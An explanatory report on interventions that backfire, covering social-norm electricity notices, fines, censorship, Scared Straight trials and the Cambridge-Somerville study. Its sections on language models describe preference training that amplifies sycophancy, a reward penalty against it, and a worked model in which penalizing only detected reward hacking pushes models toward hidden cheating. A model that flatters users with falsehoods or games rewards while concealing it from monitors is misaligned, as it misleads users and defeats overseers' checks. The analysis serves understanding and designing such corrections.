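# When Corrective Interventions Worsen the Behavior They Target

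## What counts as a backfire and how one is shown

Cooper and Schneider (1948), in *Don't Be a Sucker*, tested a wartime American film against racial prejudice by showing it to a random half of the second-year pupils at a New York high school. Among the less prejudiced pupils, 29% of those who had seen the film agreed four weeks later that hardly anyone in America would listen to a man spreading race hate, compared with 19% of those who had not. The film was meant as a warning, but it had apparently made these pupils more complacent.

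Attempts to correct behavior take many forms: a school film, a fact-check under a news story, a fine, a takedown notice, an extra round of training for a chatbot. Each has a target behavior, which is whatever its designers want less of. A backfire is the case in which the target behavior ends up more common than it would have been without the intervention. Write Y for the amount of the target behavior, and E for its average over the people, households or conversations concerned. An intervention backfires if

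E[Y with the intervention] − E[Y without it] > 0

The hardest part of showing a backfire is estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody can watch the same pupils both see a film and not see it, so the estimate has to come from a comparison group or an earlier period. Random assignment gives the best estimate, because then only chance and the intervention separate the groups. A plain before-and-after comparison is much weaker, because it can make a success look like a backfire or hide a real one. If drinking on a campus rises 5% after a campaign, in a year when it would have risen 10% anyway, the campaign worked. A campaign followed by a 2% fall in drinking backfired if drinking would otherwise have fallen 6%.

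Whether an intervention backfired also depends on the choice of Y. In 2021 the US Congress passed strict rules to keep sesame, an allergen, from contaminating other foods. Many companies found it cheaper to add sesame to their recipes and declare it on the label than to prevent contamination. The law presumably reduced the number of foods with undeclared traces of sesame, but it may well have backfired if Y is the number of foods that people with the allergy have to avoid.

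### Near neighbours of backfire

In ordinary speech, people also call several other kinds of failure backfires. One is overshoot, where the target behavior falls but the opposite error rises. For example, an office that tightens its spam filter gets less junk but starts losing invoices. The office may be worse off than before, but the filter did not increase spam.

In displacement, the target behavior falls where someone measures it but continues elsewhere or in a less visible form. An agreement between Canada and the United States from the 2000s barred people from claiming asylum in Canada if they arrived from the United States at an official border post. In the late 2010s, some migrants began crossing between the posts instead, at places such as Roxham Road on the Quebec border, and claimed asylum once inside. Canada processed thousands more applications than it had planned for. This looks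 like displacement. It would be a backfire only if there were more claims than there would have been without the agreement, and a comparison with the planned number can't show that.

An intervention can also have side effects on something it did not target. Stibe and Cugelman (2016), in *Persuasive Backfiring*, give the example of a programme that changes behavior through peer pressure but also lowers people's self-esteem. They classify this as backfiring. Under the definition above, it is a harm but not a backfire, because the targeted behavior improved.

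Last, an intervention can have no effect. The film's makers also wanted to persuade pupils that fascism could come to America, but 29% of those who saw the film agreed that it could never happen there, the same share as among those who didn't see it. Cooper and Schneider suspected that parts of the film had worked against each other, which is possible, but the film still had no average effect on this belief.

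### How language models are trained, and where the famous examples fall

Two of the four best-known examples come from AI and need some background. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but not especially useful, so developers add preference training. The model writes several answers to the same question, and human raters judge which is better. Developers use thousands of these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answer raters tend to prefer. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This repeats for many rounds. If raters tend to favor some bad kind of answer, the reward model learns to score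 it highly and the language model learns to produce it.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants when it is wrong, is the obvious candidate for such a weakness, since people like to hear that they are right. Strictly, an increase in sycophancy is a side effect rather than a backfire, because the developers were training for helpfulness and had not set out to reduce sycophancy. On a broader reading, the target was every kind of unhelpful answer, including flattering falsehoods, so training that produces more of them has backfired on that part of its target.

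Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, is easier to classify. Safety training is meant to reduce harmful answers, so it has overshot if it does that but also makes the model refuse questions like how to kill a process on a computer.

The Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it, is a backfire if the information gets more attention than it would have without the attempt. That almost certainly happened in the case that gave the effect its name. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house in Malibu, one of 12,000 pictures in a public record of the Californian coast. Before the suit the picture had been downloaded six times, twice by her own lawyers. In the month after the news broke, more than 420,000 people visited the site. There had been so few downloads before the suit that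 no control group is needed to show a backfire. Most takedowns concern material that people were already looking at, which makes it much harder to estimate how much attention it would have received otherwise.

If correcting a false belief strengthened it, that would be a backfire in the full sense, but later experiments have mostly failed to find this effect.

This report covers the whole family of effects and labels each case below by type, because the right response depends on the type. A developer who finds overshoot can reduce the correction a little, while one who finds a true backfire should probably stop applying it.

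### How a false backfire arises

A well-known field demonstration of a boomerang effect had no untreated group. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) left notices on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California, showing each household's electricity use and the neighborhood average. A random half also got a hand-drawn face, happy for households below the average and sad for those above it. Among households that got no face, heavy users cut their daily consumption from 21.47 to 20.25 kilowatt-hours, as hoped, but light users increased theirs from 10.38 to 11.27. The researchers concluded that the average had drawn light users towards higher consumption.

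Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. A household's reading in any fortnight is its usual level plus the effect of chance events, such as a holiday, guests or a hot week. Households with low readings include some that are usually thrifty and some that just had a quiet fortnight, and the latter's readings tend to rise the next time. If two readings have a correlation of r and the overall average stays the same, a group that starts at a distance d from the average will on average be at a distance r × d the next time, even without an intervention.

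The published figures fit this closely. The average over all households was about 15 kilowatt-hours a day, and the light and heavy users each moved 19% of the way toward it. A correlation of about 0.81 between readings would produce both changes even if the notices had no effect. When the groups are weighted by size, the households whose notices had no face averaged 15.3 kilowatt-hours a day both before and after the notices.

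Regression alone should have raised both groups of light users equally, but those who got a happy face barely rose, from 10.34 to 10.58. The gap between the two rises is 0.65 kilowatt-hours, with a standard error of roughly 0.45, so chance could easily have produced it. In the longer follow-up the gap is about two standard errors, but that is after the researchers dropped 41 households that did not stay on one side of the average. Even a solid gap would show only that the notice with a face did better than the notice without one. The plain notice might have done harm, but it could equally have done nothing while the face helped. Only a comparison with households that got no notice could distinguish these explanations.

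*The power of regression to the mean* (2015) reports two follow-ups that included an untreated group. Students recorded how much fruit they ate in one study and how many unhealthy snacks in the other. A week later, half of them learned how they compared with the average, and the message made no difference relative to hearing nothing. These studies measured eating rather than electricity use, so they don't refute the original result, but they do show that regression to the mean can produce a similar pattern without any message. In a retrospective on their experiment, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) report that the company Opower later sent similar comparisons to millions of homes, with untreated controls, and that average savings were 2% to 5%. Opower's messages also expressed approval, so they didn't test the comparison alone.

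Dividing people into subgroups also produces false backfires. Suppose 1,000 useless programmes each get a fair randomised trial. Researchers usually test at the two-sided 5% level, which means they call a result significant if a useless programme would produce a difference that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. About 50 of the 1,000 trials will give a significant result by chance. About 25 of those will show harm, and each could be published as a backfire. Now suppose every team also looks at ten separate subgroups, such as boys, girls, heavy users and light users. The chance that at least one subgroup shows significant harm is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, so about 220 of the 1,000 useless programmes will appear to have harmed at least one subgroup.

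The film at the start of this section is open to the same doubt. Among the more prejudiced pupils, complacency moved the other way, from 32% without the film to 26% with it. With the two groups combined, it was about 25% without the film and 28% with it, a difference of around one standard error. Cooper and Schneider had good reason to test for complacency, since earlier viewers had told interviewers that the film's street-corner agitator seemed a harmless crank. But they had not predicted the split, and found it "quite startling" that only the less prejudiced pupils reacted this way. Elsewhere they also sorted the pupils by religion, intelligence and whether their families were native-born. With that many subgroups, one surprising difference of ten points is weak evidence, though it is a reason to repeat the experiment with that subgroup named in advance.

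The same caution applies to a finding that Schultz and colleagues quote from a reanalysis of the Opower data by the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn. Electricity use rose in households that were politically conservative, used more than their neighbors, gave nothing to environmental groups and did not pay for renewable energy. The effect may be real, and the reason could plausibly be that these people don't want to resemble environmentalists, but the finding comes from a subgroup defined by four conditions.

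Collecting examples of backfires is a sensible way to learn what kinds exist, but the collection can't be used to estimate how common they are, even if every case is genuine. Stibe and Cugelman asked their academic, professional and personal networks for examples of backfiring interventions, received 47 responses and kept the 30 that showed an unintended bad outcome. Programmes that worked were never eligible, yet the paper sorts its types of backfire into high and low likelihood. Stibe and Cugelman also reasonably point out that people who run a programme that backfires risk embarrassment or their funding, and that many keep quiet. The published record could therefore contain too many backfires or too few. Finding out which would require a list of programmes drawn up before their results were known.

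### Where the names come from

The term "boomerang effect" dates from at least 1943, although histories of psychology often credit it to Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, who discussed it in a 1953 book. Jeřábek (2011), in *Merton and Lazarsfeld*, finds it in a paper that the sociologists Robert Merton and Paul Lazarsfeld gave in October 1943, based on their tests of wartime propaganda with live audiences. They described four cases in which people responded in the opposite way to the one intended. They also analysed a film meant to raise support for American entry into the war. Its scenes of Nazi cruelty made viewers angry and more willing to fight, while its scenes of the German army in action made them afraid and less willing. These two effects could cancel out, which the definition above would count as no effect on average.

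"Iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by medical treatment, and the word comes from the Greek for "physician". Wikipedia's *Iatrogenesis* dates this sense to 1924 and credits the social critic Ivan Illich with bringing the word into sociology in 1976. Researchers on social programmes have since applied it to programmes that leave their participants worse off. The term is broader than "backfire", because most harm from medicine is a side effect rather than a worsening of the disease being treated.

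The blogger Mike Masnick coined the term "Streisand effect" two years after Streisand's lawsuit. He proposed it in passing in Techdirt's *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?* (2005), which was about a beach resort that had sent a legal demand to a website of urinal photographs.

The German economist Horst Siebert coined the phrase "cobra effect" in 2001 from a story about British India. In the story, the government paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and when officials cancelled the scheme the breeders released their snakes, leaving more than before. The bounties were real. An account from the British Library (2012) describes a trial in Bangalore in 1873, where Dr Edward Nicholson paid 8 annas a cobra and villagers brought him growing numbers of them. The breeding is less certain. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial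 Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the claim to an 1873 newspaper item, which reported it as an allegation and doubted it in the same sentence. In 1877 the Bombay government opposed higher rewards, arguing that they would encourage breeding, but it cited no breeders. When it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the practice in 1887, the naturalists called it "highly improbable" and explained that villagers sometimes kept eggs they had found until they hatched.

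The Friends of Snakes Society, a snake-rescue group that wants the phrase "cobra effect" retired, found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The missing records do not prove that nobody bred cobras. But the story is still an anecdote, because showing a backfire would also require evidence that the bounty left more cobras in the wild than there would have been without it, and there is no sign that anyone counted them.

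## Theories of why a correction can strengthen its target

People still repeat the cobra story despite the lack of evidence for it, partly because it is easy to believe that if officials pay for dead snakes, someone will breed snakes. A plausible mechanism doesn't show that a backfire happened, but it does suggest which conditions to look for. For language models, one mechanism is supported by a proof.

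### Training that rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) They begin with a base model, which is the language model before it is trained on the reward model's scores. For a given question, the base model produces each possible answer y with probability π_base(y), and the reward model gives that answer a score r(y). Training adjusts the probabilities to earn a high average score without moving too far from the base model. A number β sets the balance between these two aims, and a larger β gives more weight to the score.

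This problem has an exact solution:

π_new(y) = π_base(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then divides by Z, the average of exp(βr) over the base model's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, if one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. In this idealized form, training only changes how common the base model's existing answers are and adds no new ones.

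Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows some behavior and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g is the behavior's frequency. After training, that average is E[g × exp(βr)] / Z, where E is an average over the base model's answers. Subtracting the old frequency, E[g], gives

change in frequency = (E[g × exp(βr)] − E[g] × E[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Since Z is always positive, a behavior becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that answers that show the behavior tend to carry more weight than answers that don't. The proof doesn't require g to be sycophancy. If g is the refusal of harmless requests, a positive covariance produces over-refusal. If g is the behavior that developers are training against, it produces a true backfire, with the base model as the counterfactual.

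When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and the formula becomes simpler. If the base model shows the behavior with probability p, then

change in frequency ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behavior − average reward without it)

So under weak optimization, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer scores higher on average.

Suppose the base model endorses a user's false belief in 40% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.5), about 1.65, and agreement rises to 52%. At β = 2, the factor is 2.72 and agreement rises to 64%. If the base model agreed only 2% of the time, training at β = 1 would raise that to only 3.3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify when the base model reliably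 gives the correct answer whatever the user believes. The rise from 2% to 3.3% is larger in relative terms, though, which could matter for a behavior that is rare but dangerous.

Comparing average rewards can be misleading when training is strong, because exp(βr) gives a few high scores much more weight than the rest. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 5. Correction has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and very light training at β = 0.1 lowers agreement from 40% to 39%. At β = 1, however, agreement rises to 79%. A developer who had checked only the average rewards before training would have expected agreement to fall.

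### How the bias gets into the reward

Developers commonly fit the reward model to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. The gap of 0.5 in the example therefore means raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time, which is a fairly mild bias.

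Sycophancy depends on how raters judge mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the raters' choices fit the formula and there is enough data, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds over these pairs. If the choices don't fit, the bias guarantees a gap only if it exceeds an allowance for the poor fit.

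How often raters prefer agreement is not enough to predict what training will do, because the average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat correcting answers 62% of the time, but the remaining tenth win only once in 200 comparisons. Raters then prefer agreement in 56% of all mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly below zero, so weak training would reduce sycophancy a little.

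Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a large part of the problem, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does, but they have not tested it. The conjecture is worth testing because companies learn from their users' reactions. In 2025, OpenAI said an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic because the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

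### A penalty on agreement

The same mathematics suggests a correction. Before training, subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers. If this comes out negative, no penalty is necessary. In the example with a constant gap, λ is 0.5 at any β, and agreement goes back to 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one leaves the model closest to what training would otherwise have produced, so it should sacrifice as little as possible of what training was for.

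The penalty removes only the sycophancy that training would add, so the model still endorses the false belief 40% of the time, as the base model did. It is also hard to apply, because a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement and some way to know that the user is wrong. Penalizing all agreement would cause overshoot by encouraging the model to contradict users who are right. And since people often endorse a view through tone or a selective choice of facts, training against an imperfect detector may cause displacement by favoring endorsements that the detector misses.

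Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing among several sampled answers. Whether the exact penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than cruder versions is still unknown.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested the amplification mechanism. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers meant to support the user scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model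 was more than ten times as large as the smallest.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by whether the reward model scored agreement with the user higher, and applied best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N needs no training, but like training, it favors whatever is common among high-scoring answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest.

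Part of this result was close to guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The scores for answers written on instruction also predicted what would happen with another model's ordinary answers, which is more informative. A version of that other model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor. This fits the theory, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish that the reward gap was the cause.

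The 30 to 40% figure calls for some caution because the instruction to support the user may have made responses warmer or more confident as well as more likely to agree, and the reward models may have been scoring the style. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, while commercial developers often use much larger ones. The theorem assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training stops short of that optimum and can find answers that exploit errors in the reward model, so the measured gap may not always predict the result.

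### Penalties that make hiding pay

A correction can go wrong even when its penalty targets the right behavior, if the penalty applies only when someone detects that behavior. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) analysed fines for offenders who can spend money or effort to avoid getting caught. *Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) credits Malik with the first formal model of this choice. Economists had argued that fines should be as high as possible, since a fine only moves money from one person to another. Malik argued that high fines also encourage hiding, which uses up resources, so the best fine may be lower than the maximum.

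A small example shows how this works. Cheating brings a gain of 5. The authorities detect 90% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating, and hiding costs 1. The expected payoff is the gain, minus the chance of detection times the penalty, minus any cost of hiding:

| Choice | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 4.1 | −4 | −17.5 |
| Cheat and hide it | 3.8 | 2 | −1 |
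| Stay honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose cheating brings a gain of 5 and honesty brings 0. Open cheating is caught 90% of the time. Hiding it reduces the gain by 1 but lowers the chance of being caught to 20%. With a penalty of 1, open cheating has the highest expected payoff. With a penalty of 10, open cheating is worse than honesty, but hidden cheating still yields 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 after subtracting the expected penalty and the loss from hiding. Honesty becomes the best choice only when the penalty exceeds 20. If 100 people face this choice, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduces the number caught from about 90 to about 20, which would look like a great success in the official record even though all 100 are still cheating.

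This is displacement, the worst outcome the simple model can produce. A higher penalty lowers the payoff from both kinds of cheating and doesn't change the payoff from honesty, so it can never turn an honest person into a cheat. It may fail to deter people with more to gain. For example, someone who gains 10 from cheating would still cheat and hide it at a penalty of 25, for an expected payoff of 4.

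Total misconduct can rise in richer models, where the authorities or other offenders also respond. *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) models offenders who choose how much to spend on hiding and authorities who choose how much to spend on detection. A heavier penalty can increase crime in this model only if the authorities cut their own effort, which they might do if better hiding means that each extra hour of police work catches fewer people. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) likewise finds that harsher punishment or more enforcement can increase crime when offenders can hide. It also finds that making legal work more attractive, for example through vocational programmes, reduces both crime and hiding. *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) describes a case where tougher policy leads to fewer arrests while crime rises, which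 would make the increase particularly hard to notice.

A higher fine can also make misconduct more severe. Jensen and colleagues model a cartel whose members fix prices and can each confess in return for a lower fine. If the authorities raise the fine by the same amount for every offence, staying in the cartel becomes less attractive compared with confessing, so the members spend more on hiding to hold the cartel together. This makes detection less likely, so a larger overcharge becomes worth the risk. The cartel charges less if the fine instead rises more steeply with the size of the overcharge. Without a confession scheme, any rise in the fine makes the cartel charge less. These results come from models and do not show that an actual fine had this effect.

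A developer might penalize reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the intended task, but only when a monitor catches it. The avoidance model applies here too, even if the language model doesn't weigh penalties itself, because training reweights its behavior by score. Treat the payoffs in the table as rewards, and suppose the base model is honest 80% of the time, cheats openly 15% of the time and hides its cheating 5% of the time. Training at β = 1 with no penalty would raise total cheating from 20% to 97%, and hidden cheating from 5% to 11%. With a penalty of 10, total cheating would be 32%, nearly all of it hidden. Training without the penalty is the right counterfactual, and compared with that, the penalty cuts total cheating by two-thirds and roughly triples hidden cheating, so its effect is displacement. The penalty would look like a backfire if the result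 were compared with the base model, which cheats only 20% of the time.

### Why people may do more of what a correction discourages

Explanations of why corrections backfire in people are mostly less formal. Their predictions differ, so researchers can use field trials and experiments to tell them apart.

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in a 1966 book. When people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they want to restore it, and one way is to do the forbidden thing. The theory predicts that bossy messages will backfire more than gentle ones, and that the effect will be strongest among people who value the freedom in question. A stern warning about drinking should provoke drinkers more than people who never drink. But people can also restore a sense of freedom by dismissing the message or disliking whoever sent it, so an angry reaction to a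 warning does not by itself show that the behavior got worse.

The peer contagion hypothesis is that when a programme brings together young people who are already in trouble, they may learn from each other how to misbehave and earn laughter and respect for stories about it. This resembles the mechanism in preference training, since the group approves of the behavior that the programme is trying to reduce. If contagion is the cause, the same lessons should do harm in a group but not one-to-one. The harm should grow with the time participants spend together unsupervised, and be worst for those who arrive with mild problems and meet others with serious ones. Reactance, by contrast, could occur even in one-to-one lessons.

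A fine may backfire because people treat it as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini proposed this in *A Fine is a Price* (2000), after parents at Israeli day-care centers began to arrive late more often once they were fined for it. Suppose a parent values some extra time at 12 shekels but would pay 15 to avoid the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting. That parent arrives on time. If a fine of 10 shekels makes lateness feel like an ordinary purchase, the guilt disappears and the parent arrives late, because the extra time is worth more than the fine. A fine of 30 shekels would make the parent arrive on time again.

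Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what the center might do if they were often late, and some may have feared it would expel their child. They could take the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. On this account, the fine should not backfire if the center also makes clear that it will expel children whose parents are repeatedly late.

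The two explanations imply different behavior after the center drops the fine. Parents who have learned that the center is lenient should keep coming late, but if the fine had only replaced guilt, guilt and punctuality should return. Lateness stayed high, which seems to favor the information explanation. Gneezy and Rustichini reconciled the price explanation with this result by assuming that people go on treating something as a purchase once it has had a price. They concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation, and they expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness either way.

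An alarming message may do harm by distracting people. A driver who reads a road sign giving the number of people killed that year may think about the number instead of the traffic. If distraction is the cause, the effect should be brief and close to the sign, stronger where the road demands more concentration, and perhaps stronger when the number is more shocking. Drivers need not reject the message to be distracted by it, and the most worried might be the most distracted. If reactance is the cause, drivers who resent the advice should deliberately take risks, such as speeding.

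Censorship may backfire because people treat it as evidence that the material is worth seeing. Suppose a reader thinks that 10% of obscure documents are important, and that the authorities suppress half of the important ones but only 5% of the rest. On learning that a document was suppressed, the reader should raise the chance that it is important from 10% to 53%. If the authorities suppress 40% of unimportant documents instead of 5%, the chance rises only to 12%. If this hypothesis is right, selective censorship will attract more interest than indiscriminate censorship, but only among people who notice it. The censorship will backfire only if those people can still find the material.

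Reactance could make a banned document attractive even if the authorities had chosen it at random. Publicity is a simpler explanation. News of Barbra Streisand's lawsuit, for example, may have made people curious about the photograph. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell all participants about the material and vary only whether they hear that someone tried to suppress it, and why.

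### How often the conditions hold

With different numbers, the same models predict that the correction will work. If correcting answers score 0.5 higher than agreeing ones, training at β = 1 lowers agreement from 40% to 29%. If hiding has a disutility of 4 instead of 1, a penalty of 10 is enough to make people honest. If a fine leaves guilt in place, it gives people another reason to be on time.

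Theory alone can't show how large or common these effects typically are. Shapira and colleagues measured that agreement earned a higher reward on 30 to 40% of prompts, but researchers had built those prompts around a user's suggestion or challenge. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agreement earns a higher reward in ordinary conversations, or how often preference training increases sycophancy overall. The human hypotheses likewise depend on factors such as the strength of guilt or the influence of peers, and only measurements in real settings can show how often these outweigh a correction's intended effect.

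## Field trials of programmes, penalties and warnings

### Prison visits for young offenders

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began telling visiting teenagers about rape and murder behind bars, hoping to frighten them away from crime. A television documentary in 1979 reported that 16 of 17 delinquents stayed out of trouble for three months after such a visit. More than 30 US jurisdictions copied the programme, known as Scared Straight.

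The documentary had no comparison group. The criminologist James Finckenauer then tested the programme by assigning 82 young people, some of them not delinquents, to a visit or to no visit. Over the next six months, only 59% of those who visited committed no new offence, compared with 89% of those who did not visit. Because the rate was so high without a visit, the film's figure of 94% over three months is not very impressive.

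Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, searched for every trial that assigned young people to prison visits at random, or nearly so, and had an untreated control group. They found nine, published between 1967 and 1992, with 946 participants in eight American states. Seven reported the share of each group that reoffended. An odds ratio above 1 means that the young people who visited prisons had higher odds of reoffending than the controls.

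| Programme | Participants | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan reformatory tour, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11–12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61–3.77) |
| Michigan JOLT, 1979 | 227 | little difference | little difference | 1.05 (0.54–2.07) |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44–2.66) |
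| Texas, 1981 | 160 | 36% (39% with counselling) | 28% | 1.48 (0.57–3.83) |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65–18.02) |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86–5.09) |

The intervention increased the reoffending it was meant to reduce, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.72 (95% interval 1.13 to 2.62). If 40% of a group would have reoffended without the intervention, this odds ratio means 53% would reoffend with it (95% interval 43% to 64%).

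Only two of the seven results are significant on their own, but all seven are in the direction of harm. If the visits had no effect, the chance of all seven being in that direction would be 1 in 128. The two trials that could not be pooled found no significant difference. In the Mississippi trial, one of these two, the visitors averaged 1.32 offences over a year, compared with 1.25 for the controls.

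The trials have serious faults, however. Most of the reports don't explain how the researchers randomised participants. In New Jersey, three of the eleven agencies that referred young people assigned them wrongly. In the JOLT trial, the researchers dropped participants who didn't turn up, and nobody knows how many they dropped. Petrosino and colleagues repeated the analysis without those two trials and got 1.68, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.58.

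A harsher check leaves out the two most alarming results, from New Jersey and the Michigan tour, which had only 142 participants between them. The other five trials then give a combined estimate of about 1.35, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.96. Discarding trials because their results are bad isn't fair, so this check doesn't overturn the finding. But it suggests that the visits probably increase offending by less than the headline figure, and that a large benefit is very unlikely.

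Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original documentary and a later series called *Beyond Scared Straight*, objected that the programmes have changed since these trials. Petrosino and colleagues replied that the results had not improved between 1967 and 1983. That is weak evidence about a programme designed in 2011, but Shapiro has no trial to cite in which any version worked. A new trial may be hard to fund, because agencies are reluctant to spend money testing a programme that most researchers think is useless or harmful.

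The participants' opinions would not have revealed the harm. In Illinois, young people, parents and teachers unanimously supported the visits. In California, the young people who went on the visits scored better than the controls on all eight measures of attitude, but more of them than of the controls were arrested. When that result came out, the authorities ended the evaluation but kept the programme.

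### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician who thought reformatories useless, set out in 1935 to test whether a devoted adult could keep boys from becoming criminals. Unlike prison visits, which are brief and unpleasant, his programme was long and friendly. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment as the first randomised trial in criminology.

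Cabot's staff recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class districts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. About half were "difficult" and half "average", so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 variables, including health, aggressiveness and home life, and matched 650 boys into 325 pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got help. From 1939 to 1945, counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month, for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, advised their parents and sent some of them to summer camps. The control boys got no special services.

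The early results showed no effect. By 1948, 96 treated boys and 92 controls had appeared in court. In 1956, Joan and William McCord compared the 253 pairs that had remained in the programme after 1942. More treated men than controls had been convicted of a serious crime (107 against 95), but the treated men had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344).

Joan McCord traced the men again in the mid-1970s, when they were in their forties. Two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports less encouraging figures from the records. Equal numbers of treated and control men had been convicted of a crime, but among men with a record, 78% of the treated and 67% of the controls had committed at least two crimes. Equal numbers had died, but the treated men died six years younger on average. Treated men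 also reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness, and 29% of them had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 43% of controls. Fewer than half of each group returned the questionnaire.

In a later analysis, *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, McCord (1981) classed a man's outcome as undesirable if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Of the treated men, 42% had an undesirable outcome, compared with 32% of the controls, a gap of a little over two standard errors.

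These figures made the study famous, but they are weaker evidence of a backfire than the prison-visit trials. The programme mainly targeted crime, and the same share of men became criminals in both groups. The difference in repeat offending appears only among men who already had a record, and it was the only significant one among several comparisons of criminal records. The combined measure mixes crime with illnesses that a counsellor could hardly have caused.

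The selection of the 253 pairs is also a problem. In the early 1940s the programme lacked the resources to keep helping everyone, so it dropped some of the treated boys along with their matched controls. According to Gottfredson, it dropped about 60 pairs because the treated boy had few needs, and none of those treated boys was "difficult". Welsh and colleagues list other criteria, including how cooperative the boy was and how far away his family lived. On either account, the staff decided which pairs to drop by looking only at the treated boy. If they removed treated boys who were doing well, the treated boys who remained would be worse off than their controls even if the programme had no effect.

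The boys' backgrounds fit this explanation. Of 20 pre-treatment variables, 19 favoured the controls, although each difference was small. Among the remaining pairs, the father was absent in 31% of treated families and 23% of control families. The 1948 court figures avoid the problem because they cover all 325 pairs, and they show almost no difference. But they were collected only three years after the programme ended, so they could not show harm that came later.

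Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, examined deaths up to 2017, by which time at least 446 of the 506 men had died. Eighteen treated men and 14 controls had died before age 40. In the 235 pairs where both men could be traced, the risk of dying before 40 was 1.15 times as high in the treated group (interval 0.55 to 2.43). Over the whole follow-up, treated men died at 1.18 times the rate of controls (interval 0.98 to 1.41).

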